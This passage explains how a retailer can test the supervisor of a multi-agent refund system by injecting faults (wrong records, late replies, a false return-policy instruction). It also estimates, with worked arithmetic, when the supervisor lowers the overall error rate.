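A team can measure its own supervisor by fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose and recording what happens. The retailer could run its 200 refund requests in a copy of its systems that sends no real money, with 50 requests for each of four workers and the correct decisions known in advance. Three faults test different abilities:

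| Fault | Detected if the supervisor | Repaired if | Spread if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's order record shows a wrong delivery date | Questions the date | It finds the right date and corrects the refund | The wrong date affects other decisions or the final batch |
| One worker's reply arrives after the time limit | Notices the missing work | Another worker finishes it and each customer is paid once | Other workers stall, or a customer is paid twice |
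| All four workers are told that returns close after 14 days, when the policy allows 30 | Notices the conflict with the policy | It corrects the instruction and reopens the refused requests | Workers go on refusing valid requests |

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to introduce such faults without changing the agents' code. A small program sits between an agent and its tools or the other agents and can return an error, send work to the wrong agent or delay a reply by about 15 seconds. In the refund test, the delay has to exceed the supervisor's time limit, and the slow worker should eventually finish. If the supervisor has already reassigned the refund, both workers may try to pay it. Jarmak's remedy is to number each assignment and have the payment system reject any action with an old number.

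The false premise is worth testing in separate runs because it can do the most damage. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) compared errors in one agent's input with errors in the task input shared by all agents. The shared errors lowered accuracy more in every combination of model and workflow tested.

Tests of a supervisor should introduce wrong values that look normal as well as error messages. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests plausible but wrong tool outputs separately because they don't trigger ordinary error handling. It also uses the same set of random seeds for every design it compares. Its main test gives each step a fixed chance of a fault, so longer tasks have more faults on average. With a 10% chance per step, a four-step refund has a 34% chance of at least one fault. Introducing exactly one fault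 per run makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

The retailer should also run the same requests without faults, to count false alarms and cases where the supervisor spoils a correct refund. Running the workers without a supervisor, and running a single agent alone, would show what the supervisor adds. The retailer should record the tokens and time each run uses. Before starting, it should write down what counts as a successful recovery, so that it can't adjust the standard to fit the results.

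Suppose the team corrupts one order record in each of 40 runs, and the supervisor detects 32 of the errors and repairs 16. Then c is 0.8 and r is 0.5. If it also spoils 2.5% of correct refunds in the runs without faults, g is 0.025. Rearranging the earlier condition, the supervisor reduces errors only if the workers' error rate is above

g / (cr + g) = 0.025 / 0.425 ≈ 5.9%.

This supervisor helps when workers are wrong 10% of the time but does harm when they are wrong 2% of the time. These estimates are rough, since a detection rate of 80% from 40 runs has a standard error of about six percentage points. The calculation also leaves out false instructions to the whole team (b in the formula). For those, the team should report how often the final batch still follows the 14-day rule.
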